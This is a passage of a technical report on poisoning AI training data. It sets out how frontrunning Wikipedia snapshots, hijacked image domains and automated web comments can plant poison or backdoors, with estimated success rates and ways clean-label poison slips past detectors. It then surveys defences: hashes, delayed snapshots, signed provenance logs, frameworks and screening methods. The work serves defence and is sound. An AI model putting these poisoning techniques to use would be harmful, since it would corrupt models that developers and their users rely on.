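Frontrunning is an attack on datasets built from scheduled copies of a site. Developers who train on Wikipedia download a snapshot, and snapshots of the English edition start on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers usually remove vandalism from the live site within minutes, but if an attacker edits an article just before the snapshot program copies it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently.

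The attacker therefore needs to know when the program will reach a given article. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, publishes the start time, and the program works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. The last snapshot therefore gives a good prediction of the next:

$$\hat t_i = t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here t₀ is the start of the new snapshot, and the bracketed term is the time the program took to reach article i in the previous one. Allowing for errors in both the prediction and the earlier times, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get within about an hour of the right moment. They examined 18 months of edits and found that about 32% of reversions took longer than an hour.

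To combine the two, they supposed that the attacker edits every article once, at the predicted time plus some adjustment a. The share of edits that end up in the snapshot is then at least

$$A(a) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D}\big(1 - p_{\text{rev}}(\hat t_i + a;\, t_i^{\text{high}})\big)\big(1 - \mathbb{1}[\hat t_i + a > t_i^{\text{low}}]\big)$$

D is the set of articles, and t_low and t_high are the earliest and latest times at which the program could have copied article i. The first factor is the chance that nobody reverts the edit before t_high. The second is zero if the edit comes after t_low, and one otherwise. The formula therefore uses the worst case for the attacker in both factors. With the best choice of a, the result is 6.5%.

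The joint data security guidance says that attackers could poison "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia". This figure is the share of single, well-timed edits that would survive if Wikipedia did nothing to stop someone from editing every article. Carlini and colleagues expect editing limits and IP address bans to prevent anyone from reaching it. However, an attacker who targeted only a few articles could edit each one repeatedly and succeed on more than 6.5% of them.

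Smaller Wikipedia editions are often more exposed because their snapshots finish sooner and are easier to predict. Of 35 other languages the researchers tested, 22 were easier to poison than English, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

### Hashes, download checks and repeat visits

Carlini and colleagues propose hash checks of the kind described earlier to defend against split-view poisoning. The publisher hashes each image when first collecting it, and the user's download program discards any image that no longer matches its hash. This blocks the attack completely, provided the list is trustworthy and the original image was clean.

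The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference considered it a weakness of the research that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that large datasets had lacked this protection throughout the past decade, and suggested this was because websites routinely resize, crop and re-encode their images, which changes the hashes. Of the 3.3 million original images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. A user who enforced the check would have discarded 1.8 million available images, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

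A perceptual hash stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, so checking downloads against one would keep more of the pictures. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. But an attacker can alter a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so this check mostly protects against accidental changes.

A cryptographic hash also protects only data that was clean when the publisher computed it. If an attacker buys a domain before the publisher downloads an image from it, the hash will match the attacker's image. The same can happen if a publisher adds hashes to an old list by downloading the images again. A hash can reveal a replaced image only if it was computed from the image itself. One version of LAION-5B had hashes of the addresses and captions, which don't change when an attacker replaces an image.

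Publishing hashes helps only if users check them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two old collections of celebrity photographs, had hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, they found only one per dataset that could verify them. The one for PubFig required the user to run a separate program to do so.

The NSA and its partners also want publishers to revisit the listed addresses periodically and either remove changed items or flag them for review. This could catch a hijacked domain months before a user does, but there are too many changes to review by hand. Between November 2021 and April 2022, about 175 million images in LAION-400M changed more than slightly, as measured by a model that compares pictures. Automatic checks on domain ownership could narrow the search. When Carlini and colleagues examined a few thousand of the sites with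 changed images, they found many that still had the same owner, were for sale or had redacted ownership records, and none that looked malicious. However, an attacker who recognises the publisher's computers could send them the original picture and everyone else the poisoned one.

### Random and delayed snapshots

Frontrunning depends on precise timing, so one countermeasure is to copy the articles in random order. Volunteers take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism on the English Wikipedia. If a randomly ordered snapshot took 24 hours, a bad edit would be live for roughly a tenth of that time, and about 90% of such edits would miss the snapshot.

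The other method is to make a draft snapshot, hold it back, and include any corrections made in the meantime. Volunteers revert about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would cut the vandalism that remains by a factor of five. Only trusted moderators should be able to change the draft, or an attacker could use the delay to delete good material. The joint guidance recommends both methods, though it describes the second as freezing edits until reviewers have seen them. A delay seems the better choice, because users of a twice-monthly snapshot would lose little by waiting a day.

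Neither method helps much with articles that few people watch, or in languages with few moderators. An attacker with many accounts could also keep restoring the same edit. Both methods depend on a moderator recognising a malicious edit, and the NSA and its partners acknowledge that subtle changes may look valid to a reviewer and still affect what a model learns.

### What publishers have changed since 2023

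Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers of all ten datasets. By 2024, six had SHA-256 hashes (a standard cryptographic type) of their images: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. PubFig and FaceScrub also had cryptographic hashes, bringing the total to eight. COYO-700M still had only a perceptual hash, and VGG Face had none.

The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the download tool responsible for about three quarters of the requests to their domains. This was probably the most useful change, since a single tool reaches most users, but users have to turn the check on. The publishers of LAION-400M made their hashes optional too because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

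Three more image datasets, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, appeared after the first version of Carlini and colleagues' paper, and none had hashes. The publishers who acted on the warning seem to be mainly those who received it directly. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the frontrunning problem, but the paper doesn't report any change to the snapshot schedule.

### Crawled pages and agreement between sites

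Hashes and delayed snapshots can't protect a fresh crawl of the web, because it has no trusted original to compare against and no moderator. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many language model developers use, copies whatever it finds. The size of a change isn't a useful warning sign either, because honest owners also rewrite their pages completely.

Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting content only if many different websites carry it. For example, a developer might keep an image and its caption only if the pair appears on several unrelated sites, so that an attacker could not poison the data just by buying one domain. They left the details to future work because the right test depends on how the developer uses the data. The joint guidance nevertheless recommends this approach to anyone who trains on crawled pages.

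Requiring data to appear in more than one place has drawbacks that the guidance doesn't discuss. A strict rule would remove much of what makes the web useful for training, because it appears in only one place. Developers also routinely delete duplicates, as the same guidance tells them to, so they would have to count the copies first.

A more serious problem is that an attacker may not need to own many sites to appear on them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attacker who posts comments automatically on other people's pages. They estimated the chance that a comment reaches the training data by multiplying three probabilities:

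$$P(\text{include}) = \underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{text extraction keeps them}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}} \approx 0.13\%$$

The first figure comes from a sample of 181,857 pages in Common Crawl. For the other two, the researchers replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages, without posting on live sites, and ran the copies through software that developers use to prepare training text. The 0.034 estimate counts every page with a detected comment system as open to the attacker, so it is probably too high for sites that require an account or moderate comments.

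Graf and colleagues cite experiments in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. At the 0.13% rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get that many into the training data. By the same figures, an attacker who tried only crawled pages with comment sections would need about 6,300. Getting 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles in would take some 3,800 edits at the 6.5% rate. Independent sites that all carry the same comment could therefore satisfy a rule based on agreement, unless the developer removes comments before counting. Removing comments would also discard a lot of ordinary conversation. Graf and colleagues found that attackers can't use automated advertisements in the same way, because the ads' content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers save.

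Poison that reaches the training data may still have little effect. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, using pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. The models learned the preference, but fine-tuning on clean data removed most of it. About 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and under 15% in one with 709 million parameters. But the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, described earlier, became more reliable as models grew, so larger models aren't safer in general.

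Some people now openly try to poison crawled data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines Poison Fountain, a service from December 2025 that offers a public feed of poisoned material. It also examines two "tarpits", programs that trap crawlers in endless generated pages. Opponents of AI disagree about whether such tools work. In the discussions the researchers analysed, four threads contained doubts that the output reaches training data, and one contained a claim that it does.

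### What the frameworks ask of data sources

The joint guidance has the most detailed advice on web data, with separate countermeasures for curated lists, scheduled snapshots and crawled pages. It tells organisations to use authoritative sources where possible, check third-party data before storing it, and sign the dataset on arrival. The advice to use authoritative sources is workable for a hospital that gets records from a national registry, but much less helpful for a crawl of millions of domains. The guidance calls judgements about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". Even a respected source can be vulnerable, as Wikipedia is to frontrunning.

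In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues recommend publishing hashes and verifying downloads as a basic protection against domain hijacking. This is sound advice for lists such as LAION-400M but doesn't help with a new crawl. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* links to material on both split-view poisoning and frontrunning. It recommends vetting data vendors rigorously and verifying that data is legitimate at every stage of development. Vetting suits purchased data, where the buyer can ask questions and refuse to pay, but developers have no contract with the thousands of site owners whose pictures appear in a list of web images.

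PromptRiskDB's *Web-Scale Data Poisoning* reproduces the ATLAS case study of split-view poisoning and labels it an exercise by researchers, not a real attack. PromptRiskDB also lists ATLAS mitigations for poisoned public datasets, including verifying published data before use and keeping an inventory of a system's AI components.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) covers data sources and downloads in its principles on securing the supply chain and on documenting data, models and prompts. ETSI did not design the standard for academics who build systems purely for research, though academics also publish datasets that companies later use. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile recommends the same rigour for training data as for software, and Google's SAIF assigns this responsibility to the model's creators.

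### Could large developers avoid web-crawled data?

The NSA and its partners give the strictest advice on sources. They say an organisation without the resources to vet web-crawled data should not use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists.

Developers of large language models could hardly follow this if it applied to them. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent public training corpus, and all of the documents in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of Dolma 3. Florian Tramèr, one of Carlini's co-authors, told IEEE Spectrum that large models need so much data that developers scrape a huge part of the internet, which makes quality control extremely hard. A developer could buy licensed text or crawl only selected sites, but avoiding crawled pages entirely would mean replacing nearly the whole corpus.

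The agencies don't specify how much vetting is enough, so it is unclear whether large developers' resources exempt them from this advice. They call the filtering of web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" and decline to prescribe precise methods. A strict reading would rule out crawled data for everyone, since nobody can vet trillions of words to a known standard. The agencies probably intended a looser reading that exempts any company with a filtering team, given that they also tell the builders of large models to make every effort to filter their data.

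The advice is more realistic for an organisation that trains its own small model. A hospital, for example, can build a classifier from its own scans without using any web data. If it instead fine-tunes a model that another developer trained on crawled pages, it may inherit the effects of any poisoned data the developer missed, even though it has followed the advice for its own data.

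## Recording where data came from and signing it

A hash check shows that a download matches the publisher's copy. The organisation's staff and software then change the data by removing duplicates, correcting labels, cropping pictures and merging datasets. The publisher's hash stops matching after the first legitimate change, so it can no longer reveal tampering. The organisation therefore needs its own provenance record that an intruder or dishonest employee cannot rewrite unnoticed.

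### One signature for a billion records

The organisation starts by hashing each record. The hash should cover everything that affects training, including the label. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes this method for a set of sound recordings, and computes for recording i

$$\ell_i = \text{SHA-256}(\text{id}_i \,\|\, y_i \,\|\, h_i^{\text{wav}} \,\|\, h_i^{\text{feat}})$$

Here id is the recording's identifier, y is its label, and the two h terms are hashes of the audio file and of the features that software extracts from it. The double bars join the items end to end. Changing only the label still changes ℓ.

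The organisation can cover the whole dataset with one signature by combining the hashes into a hash tree, or Merkle tree. A program joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which halves the number of hashes. It repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains, and the organisation signs that. Altering, adding or deleting a record changes the root, whereas separate signatures on a billion hashes wouldn't reveal that someone had deleted a record.

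A tree over n records has about log₂ n levels above the records. Since 2³⁰ is roughly 1.07 billion, a billion records need 30 levels. To prove that one record belongs to the signed set, the owner supplies the record and the 30 hashes s₁ to s₃₀ that the program paired with it on the way up. The checker then computes

$$r = H(\ldots H(H(\ell_i \,\|\, s_1)\,\|\, s_2)\ldots \|\, s_{30})$$

with each pair in its original left-right order, and compares r with the signed root. At 32 bytes per hash the proof takes 960 bytes, whereas a full list of the hashes would take 32 gigabytes. The checker doesn't need the rest of the dataset, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) points out, so a company could confirm to an auditor that it trained on a particular web page without handing over everything else.

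Proving that a page was absent is harder. An ordinary tree can't show this, but if the owner sorts the hashes before building the tree, two neighbouring hashes show that no page whose hash falls between them was in the set.

The tree also speeds up an investigation. If the root doesn't match and the organisation has kept the original tree, an investigator can compare the old and new trees from the top, follow the branch that differs, and find a single altered record in about 30 steps.

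### Logging changes and checking before training

The NSA and its partners want organisations to store every permanent change to an item, such as cropping a picture, as a new entry with a note of what changed. Temporary changes that software makes during training don't need an entry. But an attacker who altered that software could corrupt the data after the stored copy had passed every check, so the software needs protection too.

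The log can be a hash tree in which new entries go only at the end. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) also includes the root of one stage's tree in the next stage's tree, so altering an old entry would change all the later roots. An administrator with the signing key could still rebuild the log and sign it again, and this would be detectable only if someone else had kept an earlier root. *Poisoned Acoustics* therefore suggests publishing each root in an outside log.

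The agencies accept that an organisation may have to delete old material, which conflicts with an append-only database. One solution is to delete the record but keep its hash, which leaves the tree intact. However, anyone could still guess a short, predictable record, such as a postcode, and check the guess against the hash. Adding a random number to the record before hashing prevents this. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* adds one to model parameters before hashing them.

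The agencies want the organisation to verify the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, to abort the run and audit the whole database. A certificate only links a signing key to its owner, so the training software also has to recompute the root from the data and compare it with the signed root. *Poisoned Acoustics* does this before loading any data.

The agencies also recommend signatures that resist attack by a future quantum computer. Common methods, including ECDSA, would not resist such an attack. This matters more for datasets than for many other files, because developers may rely on a dataset for years after someone signs it.

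### How much the checks cost

The most detailed measurements of these checks are in *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), which uses ECDSA. It compares an ordinary processor with a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip used to train most models, on datasets of 50,000 small images and 40,000 pieces of text. On the ordinary processor, hashing and checking signatures took 41% of the time needed to load and prepare the images, and 76% of the time for the text. On the GPU, the shares fell to 13% and 5%.

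Training software usually shuffles the records, but the root of a hash tree depends on their order. Gan and Ghodsi therefore add the hashes together instead:

$$\text{LtHash}(M_1,\ldots,M_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} h(M_i) \bmod q$$

The sum is the same whatever order the records are read in, and the program can keep a separate running total for each supplier of data. But a total is complete only after the program has read all of that supplier's data, and by then the model has already trained on it once. A developer who finds a mismatch then has to discard that training. A sum also can't provide a short proof for a single record, as a hash tree can. *PAL*M* (2026), which uses a similar method, suggests a hash tree for anyone who needs to check only part of a dataset.

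Storing a hash and a source label for every item added 6.5% to the size of the image set and 5% to the text set. The images were only 32 pixels square, so the percentage increase would be much smaller for ordinary photographs.

Checking a model also takes time. Hashing one with 1.6 billion parameters took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, and a GPU was up to 269 times faster. At the slowest of these rates, one processor would need about ten days to hash 300 terabytes of pictures, but many processors could share the work.

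Spoczynski and colleagues tested a more complete system, which records each step of the pipeline and runs the code in a protected part of the processor. The hardware signs a report on the software that is running, so a verifier can detect changes such as altered cropping code. The system made training less than 8% longer in their tests. They call these results preliminary, and they only fine-tuned existing models. Neither team measured a full pre-training run.

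These figures also leave out staff time. For an organisation with many old datasets, finding out where the data came from could easily cost more than hashing it.

### Formats for provenance records

Other organisations can use these records only if their software can read the format. Several formats now exist, and they record different things.

A bill of materials lists the components of a product. CycloneDX and SPDX are the two main formats for software, and both now cover models and datasets. A CycloneDX entry for a model can include its hashes, its training datasets and a "pedigree" of the components it derives from. SPDX has fields for how a dataset was collected and processed, and can link a model to its training data. Many of these fields are optional, so two valid bills can differ greatly in detail.

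In May, the G7 (2026) tried to set a common minimum for what an AI system's software bill of materials should contain. Italy's and Germany's cyber agencies led the work on the document, which groups the information into seven clusters, including one for datasets and one for models. According to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the elements include hashes, dataset provenance and sensitivity, and model lineage, meaning the earlier models and data from which a model descends. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* adds that the dataset cluster covers data from the model's whole life, so fine-tuning data belongs in it too. The signature element is in the cluster that describes the bill itself, so a reader who wants to know whether a dataset has changed has to compare its hash with the one in the bill.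 France's cyber agency, ANSSI, expects revisions, according to its *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

In-toto and SLSA are frameworks for recording how a file was made. An in-toto attestation is a signed statement that identifies a file by its hash and makes a claim about it. SLSA defines one such claim, which covers the build system, its settings and the inputs, which for a model would include the training data. In-toto can also check that the expected people carried out each step in the expected order, which could reveal that someone skipped screening a dataset.

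Model signing is simpler. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a format for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry coalition for AI security CoSAI, explains that the software hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. A user who needs only some of the files can check just those. CoSAI says the same approach can work for datasets once the software is ready, and expects later releases of the signing software to support signed provenance. For now, a signature in this format identifies the model's publisher and reveals any later change to the files, but doesn't identify the training data.

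Content Credentials are signed metadata in a picture, video or other media file that record who made it, with what tool, and how people edited it. The joint data security guidance recommends them but notes that they can't show whether the content is true. They suit new photographs from a news agency better than the billions of pictures already online. Websites often remove metadata when they re-encode pictures, and most pictures already online have no credentials, so a developer who rejected every picture without them would have almost none left.

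The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has a standard set of fields for describing a dataset, including who issued it, where and when the data originated, how it was collected, its licence and its intended use. These fields mainly help a company decide whether it may use a dataset. They can also help with poisoning, since the issuer and collection dates indicate who could have tampered with the data and when.

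| Format | What it records | Main weakness against poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| CycloneDX and SPDX | Components, including datasets and parent models | Many optional fields |
| SLSA and in-toto | Who made a file, how and from what | Must trust whoever signs the statement |
| OpenSSF model signing | Hashes of all a model's files and who signed them | No record of training data yet |
| Content Credentials | Origin and edits of one media file | Missing from most existing pictures |
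| Data and Trust Alliance standards | Source, history and permitted uses of a dataset | Designed for choosing data, not detecting changes |

### Keeping the record when one model becomes another

Google (2025) notes that the teams that train a model, fine-tune it and build it into an application may belong to different companies. These teams often exchange models through public hubs. According to OpenSSF, a hub gives users no indication that an uploaded model is the one its developer meant to produce.

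CoSAI wants a new signature whenever someone retrains, fine-tunes or otherwise alters a model. The new record should carry forward what the developer verified about the parent model. Spoczynski and colleagues enforce this by putting the hash of each input's attestation into the output's attestation. A customer can then follow the chain from a finished chatbot back to the first dataset, if everyone along the way took part.

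CoSAI recommends signing a model at the end of training and again at publication, because an insider could alter it in between. Gan and Ghodsi go further and check the model each time it loads. They cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's models. Their method would detect an employee's changes to a stored file, unless that employee was authorised to sign.

Hashing each layer of a model separately lets a developer who fine-tunes only some layers show that the others still match the original. A reviewer can then concentrate on the layers that changed.

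Some changes to a model leave no layers that match the original. Quantization, for example, stores a model's parameters with less precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack in which a model appears harmless until someone quantizes it. The publisher could sign the original and an honest user could create the harmful version, so the signature would offer little protection. A lineage record would at least help investigators trace the harmful version back to the publisher.

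In distillation, a new model learns from another model's outputs. The two may share no parameters, and comparing hashes will not reveal the connection. The record therefore depends on the developer honestly naming the model whose outputs were used.

### What the seven frameworks ask for

The joint guidance is the most specific of the seven about signatures and logs, and the ETSI baseline is the most specific about what to record for data from the web.

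| Framework | What to record | Who signs | Append-only record | Derived models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint data security guidance | Origin, path through the system and each permanent change | A curator or user on arrival, then whoever makes a change | Yes, where feasible | Track training data through model lineages |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Provenance, with no list of fields | Not specified | Not specified | Use provenance information for third-party models |
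| NIST's risk frameworks | Provenance of training data, with no standard list of fields | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation | Covered under supplier risk |
| MITRE ATLAS | Source and all modifications | Not specified for datasets | Not specified | List what went into the model in a bill of materials |
| OWASP's AI guidance | Origins and transformations | Suppliers of models | Suggests version control for data | Use a bill of materials |
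| Google's SAIF | Integrity protection for data, models and code, with no list of fields | Not specified, but model creators are responsible | Not specified | Not specified |
| ETSI baseline | Where public data came from, how and when the developer obtained it, and how the model uses it | No signature, but developers publish hashes of model components they share | Requires an audit trail, not an append-only one | Share documentation with those who operate the system |

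ETSI requires these details because developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The minimum record for a scraped page is its address and the date and time of collection. In the hijacked domain example, a developer with this record could check whether it had downloaded the pictures before or after the domain changed hands. A signed log without addresses and dates would be much less useful for this check.

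The joint guidance gives more protection against insiders. An employee could edit an ordinary audit trail to hide a change, but would find it much harder to alter a signed log whose roots other people hold. ETSI's requirement is easier to enforce through a contract because it is one of the standard's "shall" provisions. A developer would benefit from recording ETSI's fields in the kind of log that the agencies describe.

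OWASP gives the most practical advice about formats. Its Top 10 recommends CycloneDX, which OWASP maintains, but an organisation could record much the same information in SPDX. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is less concrete. It suggests adding provenance and integrity attestation after data sanitization, the removal of suspect examples. The NSA and its partners recommend signing data when it arrives. An organisation can do both by signing the raw data on arrival and then logging the sanitized version as a signed revision. It will then still have the original if it later discovers that sanitization removed too little or too much.

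### Supplier certificates

The joint guidance recommends that organisations buying datasets or models strongly consider getting formal certification from suppliers that their systems are free from known compromised data. It also recommends that developers of foundation models, the large general models that others build on, certify that their training data contained no known compromised data.

The word "known" makes this a weak promise. There is no widely accepted public list of poisoned examples to check data against, as there is for computer viruses. Carlini and colleagues found only one suspicious domain in the two image datasets they searched, so either publisher could have signed such a certificate almost truthfully, even if the data contained an unnoticed backdoor. A supplier that never screens its data could sign most easily, because it would know of nothing wrong.

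The agencies ask more of the people who compile web datasets. When these curators publish a dataset, they should certify, to the best of their ability, that it contains no malicious or inaccurate material. Nobody could establish this for five billion pictures, and "to the best of their ability" probably means that curators are only certifying that they made an effort.

A certificate still has some value. CoSAI describes a signed attestation as a claim by an identifiable party, and a customer who discovers that the claim was false can stop trusting that party. The signature also makes it hard for the supplier to deny making the claim. But CoSAI goes too far when it writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", because a valid signature on a poisoned model is evidence that the producer released it.

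The joint guidance makes a better suggestion elsewhere, that suppliers should ideally attest to their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. Customers can examine this kind of claim. A useful certificate would give the root hash of the exact dataset, the date, the screening method, the number of examples it removed and the results of a test with planted poison. A supplier that sorted its hash tree could also prove that the dataset didn't contain a particular file on a customer's list of bad files. However, an attacker could evade that check by changing one pixel, which would change the file's hash.

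A supplier could also certify one dataset and train the model on another. In Proof-of-Learning, the trainer saves copies of the model during training, along with the data used between one copy and the next. A verifier repeats some of the steps and compares the results. According to *SciCheck* (2026), researchers later showed that a dishonest trainer could produce records that pass this test with less work than honest training takes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) instead uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Even a perfect proof of this kind would show only which data the supplier used, and that data could still contain poison.

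### Signed poison and incomplete records

Signatures have the same limit. They show only that the data hasn't changed since it was signed, so poison added before signing, like the doctored dog picture, passes the check. A common and strong argument for keeping provenance records is that they narrow the search once someone suspects poisoning. Suppose a billion records came from 10,000 sources and an investigator finds one bad example. The log identifies its source, and the investigator can start with the other records from that source, on average about 100,000. The log also shows which datasets and models include those records, so the developer can warn the affected customers. But someone has to find the first bad example by other means, and provenance helps less when an attacker has spread the poison over many sources, for instance through automated comments on thousands of websites.

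Records of where data came from are thin for many public datasets and models, which limits how much they can help. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* cites work by the Data Provenance Initiative, whose researchers found ambiguous or missing information about licensing and attribution across widely used text collections. That is a poor sign for security, since a security investigation requires more detail than a licence check. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that few developers of foundation models publish key details about their data sources. Kressel and colleagues likewise found that vendors of commercial language models don't describe their training data well. None of these sources gives a percentage for 2025 or 2026, and measurements of the records' completeness are much scarcer than measurements of speed.

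Signing of finished models has progressed further. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, and OpenSSF reports that it has also integrated its signing format into Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets. Customers can use the signature to confirm that a model in NVIDIA's catalogue came from NVIDIA, but not to find out what data the model was trained on.

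## Screening training data for poisoned examples

Provenance records help an investigator only after somebody has found a poisoned example. Developers try to find such examples by screening the data before training, a practice also called data sanitization. Every screening method assumes that poison differs from clean data in some way, such as by lowering a model's accuracy, looking unusual, or leaving a trace inside a trained network. Each assumption holds for some attacks, but an attacker who knows which one a developer relies on can try to make poison that violates it.

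### Removing examples that lower accuracy

RONI tests whether each example does harm. The name usually stands for "Reject On Negative Impact", though Vassilev and colleagues expand it as "Region of Non-Interest". The developer trains a model on a small trusted set T and measures its accuracy A on held-out data. The developer then adds one candidate example x, trains again, and rejects x if

$$A(T \cup \{x\}) < A(T) - t$$

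where t is a small allowance for random variation between training runs.

This test suits availability poisoning. In the handwritten-digit experiment described earlier, a single poisoned example did enough damage for the test to detect easily. Backdoors are much harder to catch this way. The yellow-square and flower backdoors barely changed the sign classifier's accuracy on clean images even with all the poisoned photographs in the training data, so the effect of any one photograph would be too small to distinguish from random variation.

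Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, consider the method impractical for deep networks because the number of training runs grows with the size of the dataset. A set of 50,000 images would need about 50,000 runs.

RONI can give the wrong answer if poison has also reached the held-out data. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) poisoned models that describe computer code in words. On a test set that was also 10% poisoned, the poisoned models scored about 26 on BLEU, which measures how closely a model's text matches a reference text, while the clean model scored 17.69. A developer who trusted that test set would have preferred the poisoned model, and RONI would have kept the poisoned examples.

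### Outlier detection

Outlier detection doesn't require a new training run for each example. In its simplest form, the developer averages the examples in each class and removes any example that is too far from its class average:

$$\|x_i - \mu_{y_i}\| > r$$

Here μ is the average for x_i's labeled class, and r is a distance the developer chooses. The method works if poisoned examples are both rare and unusual.

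If poisoned examples aren't rare, they shift the average towards themselves and start to look normal. Chen and colleagues report this kind of problem with one outlier defence, which became much less effective without a trusted dataset to set the averages. When at least 30% of the data was poisoned, an attacker could even produce stronger attacks.

Poisoned examples that aren't especially unusual are hard to tell apart from unusual clean ones. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) compared 5,000 clean images with 500 poisoned ones. Measurements of the raw images did not separate the two groups. The network's internal representations separated them somewhat better, but the sizes of the clean and poisoned representations still overlapped substantially, so a filter strict enough to remove most of the poisoned images would also have removed many clean ones.

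The choice of measurement matters most for clean-label attacks. The doctored dog picture described earlier lies next to a fish in the network's representation. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a defence that compares each example with its nearest neighbours in that representation. The picture is labelled "dog" but its neighbours would mostly be labelled "fish", which is a good reason to remove it. This works only if the developer's network represents the picture in much the same way as the network the attacker designed it for.

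Another approach is to train several models on different parts of the data and have them vote on each example. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as the first sanitization procedure for unlabelled data, and its inventors used it on network traffic. It should work as long as only a minority of the parts contain poisoned examples.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues developed a more sensitive test for backdoors. A trigger that reliably predicts a label is useful to a network during training, so the network learns to represent it strongly. As a result, the poisoned examples in a class tend to differ from the clean ones in the same direction. The developer looks for that direction as follows:

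1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Take each example's representation R(x), a list of numbers from one of the network's later layers.
3. Within each class, subtract the average representation R̂ and find the direction v in which the remaining differences vary most (the top right singular vector of the matrix of differences).
4. Give each example an outlier score, remove the examples with the highest scores, and train a new network from scratch.

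The score of example i is

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The developer must set an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the method removes 1.5 times that many examples from every class.

Tran and colleagues tested this screening method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. In their main results, the network misclassified 74% to 99.9% of test images with the trigger before screening. Screening left between 0 and 57 poisoned images in the data. After retraining, the error rate on images with the trigger differed by less than one percentage point from that of a network trained without poisoned images.

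The method removes a lot of clean data. With a limit of 250 poisoned images, it removes, as described, 375 images from each class, or 3,750 in total, at least 3,500 of them clean. That loss may not matter to a developer with plenty of photographs, but it would matter to a hospital with a few hundred scans of a rare disease.

The mathematics also shows when the method should work. Suppose a share ε of a class is poisoned, and Δ is the difference between the average clean representation and the average poisoned one. The poison then adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance in the direction of Δ. If the natural variance is at most σ² in any direction, Tran and colleagues prove that the score separates nearly all the poison from nearly all the clean data whenever

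$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The smaller the share of poisoned examples, the further they must be from the clean data for the method's guarantee to hold. The required distance is about 8σ at a share of 10%, 24σ at 1%, and 77σ at 0.1%. The method may also work at smaller distances, but without this guarantee.

Clean-label poisoning can keep Δ small whatever share of the data is poisoned. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested a detector on poisoned images that had correct labels and no visible trigger. The researchers told the detector which class was poisoned, which a real developer wouldn't know, and let it remove 135 of 800 images, although only 100 were poisoned. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half in its best case.

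### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues use the same kind of internal representation but cluster it. They train a network on the untrusted data, record the activity of its last hidden layer for every example, and compress those records into fewer dimensions. They then split each class into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm. The network may classify both a stop sign with a yellow sticker and an ordinary speed-limit sign as "speed limit" based on different features, and that difference should appear in the hidden layer.

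The algorithm always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the developer still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues suggest three tests:

- *Size.* Clean classes tended to split roughly in half. If the developer expects at most 10% poison, a cluster with less than 10% of the class is suspicious.
- *Separation.* The silhouette score measures how distinct the clusters are. In their experiments, a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 separated clean classes from poisoned ones reasonably well.
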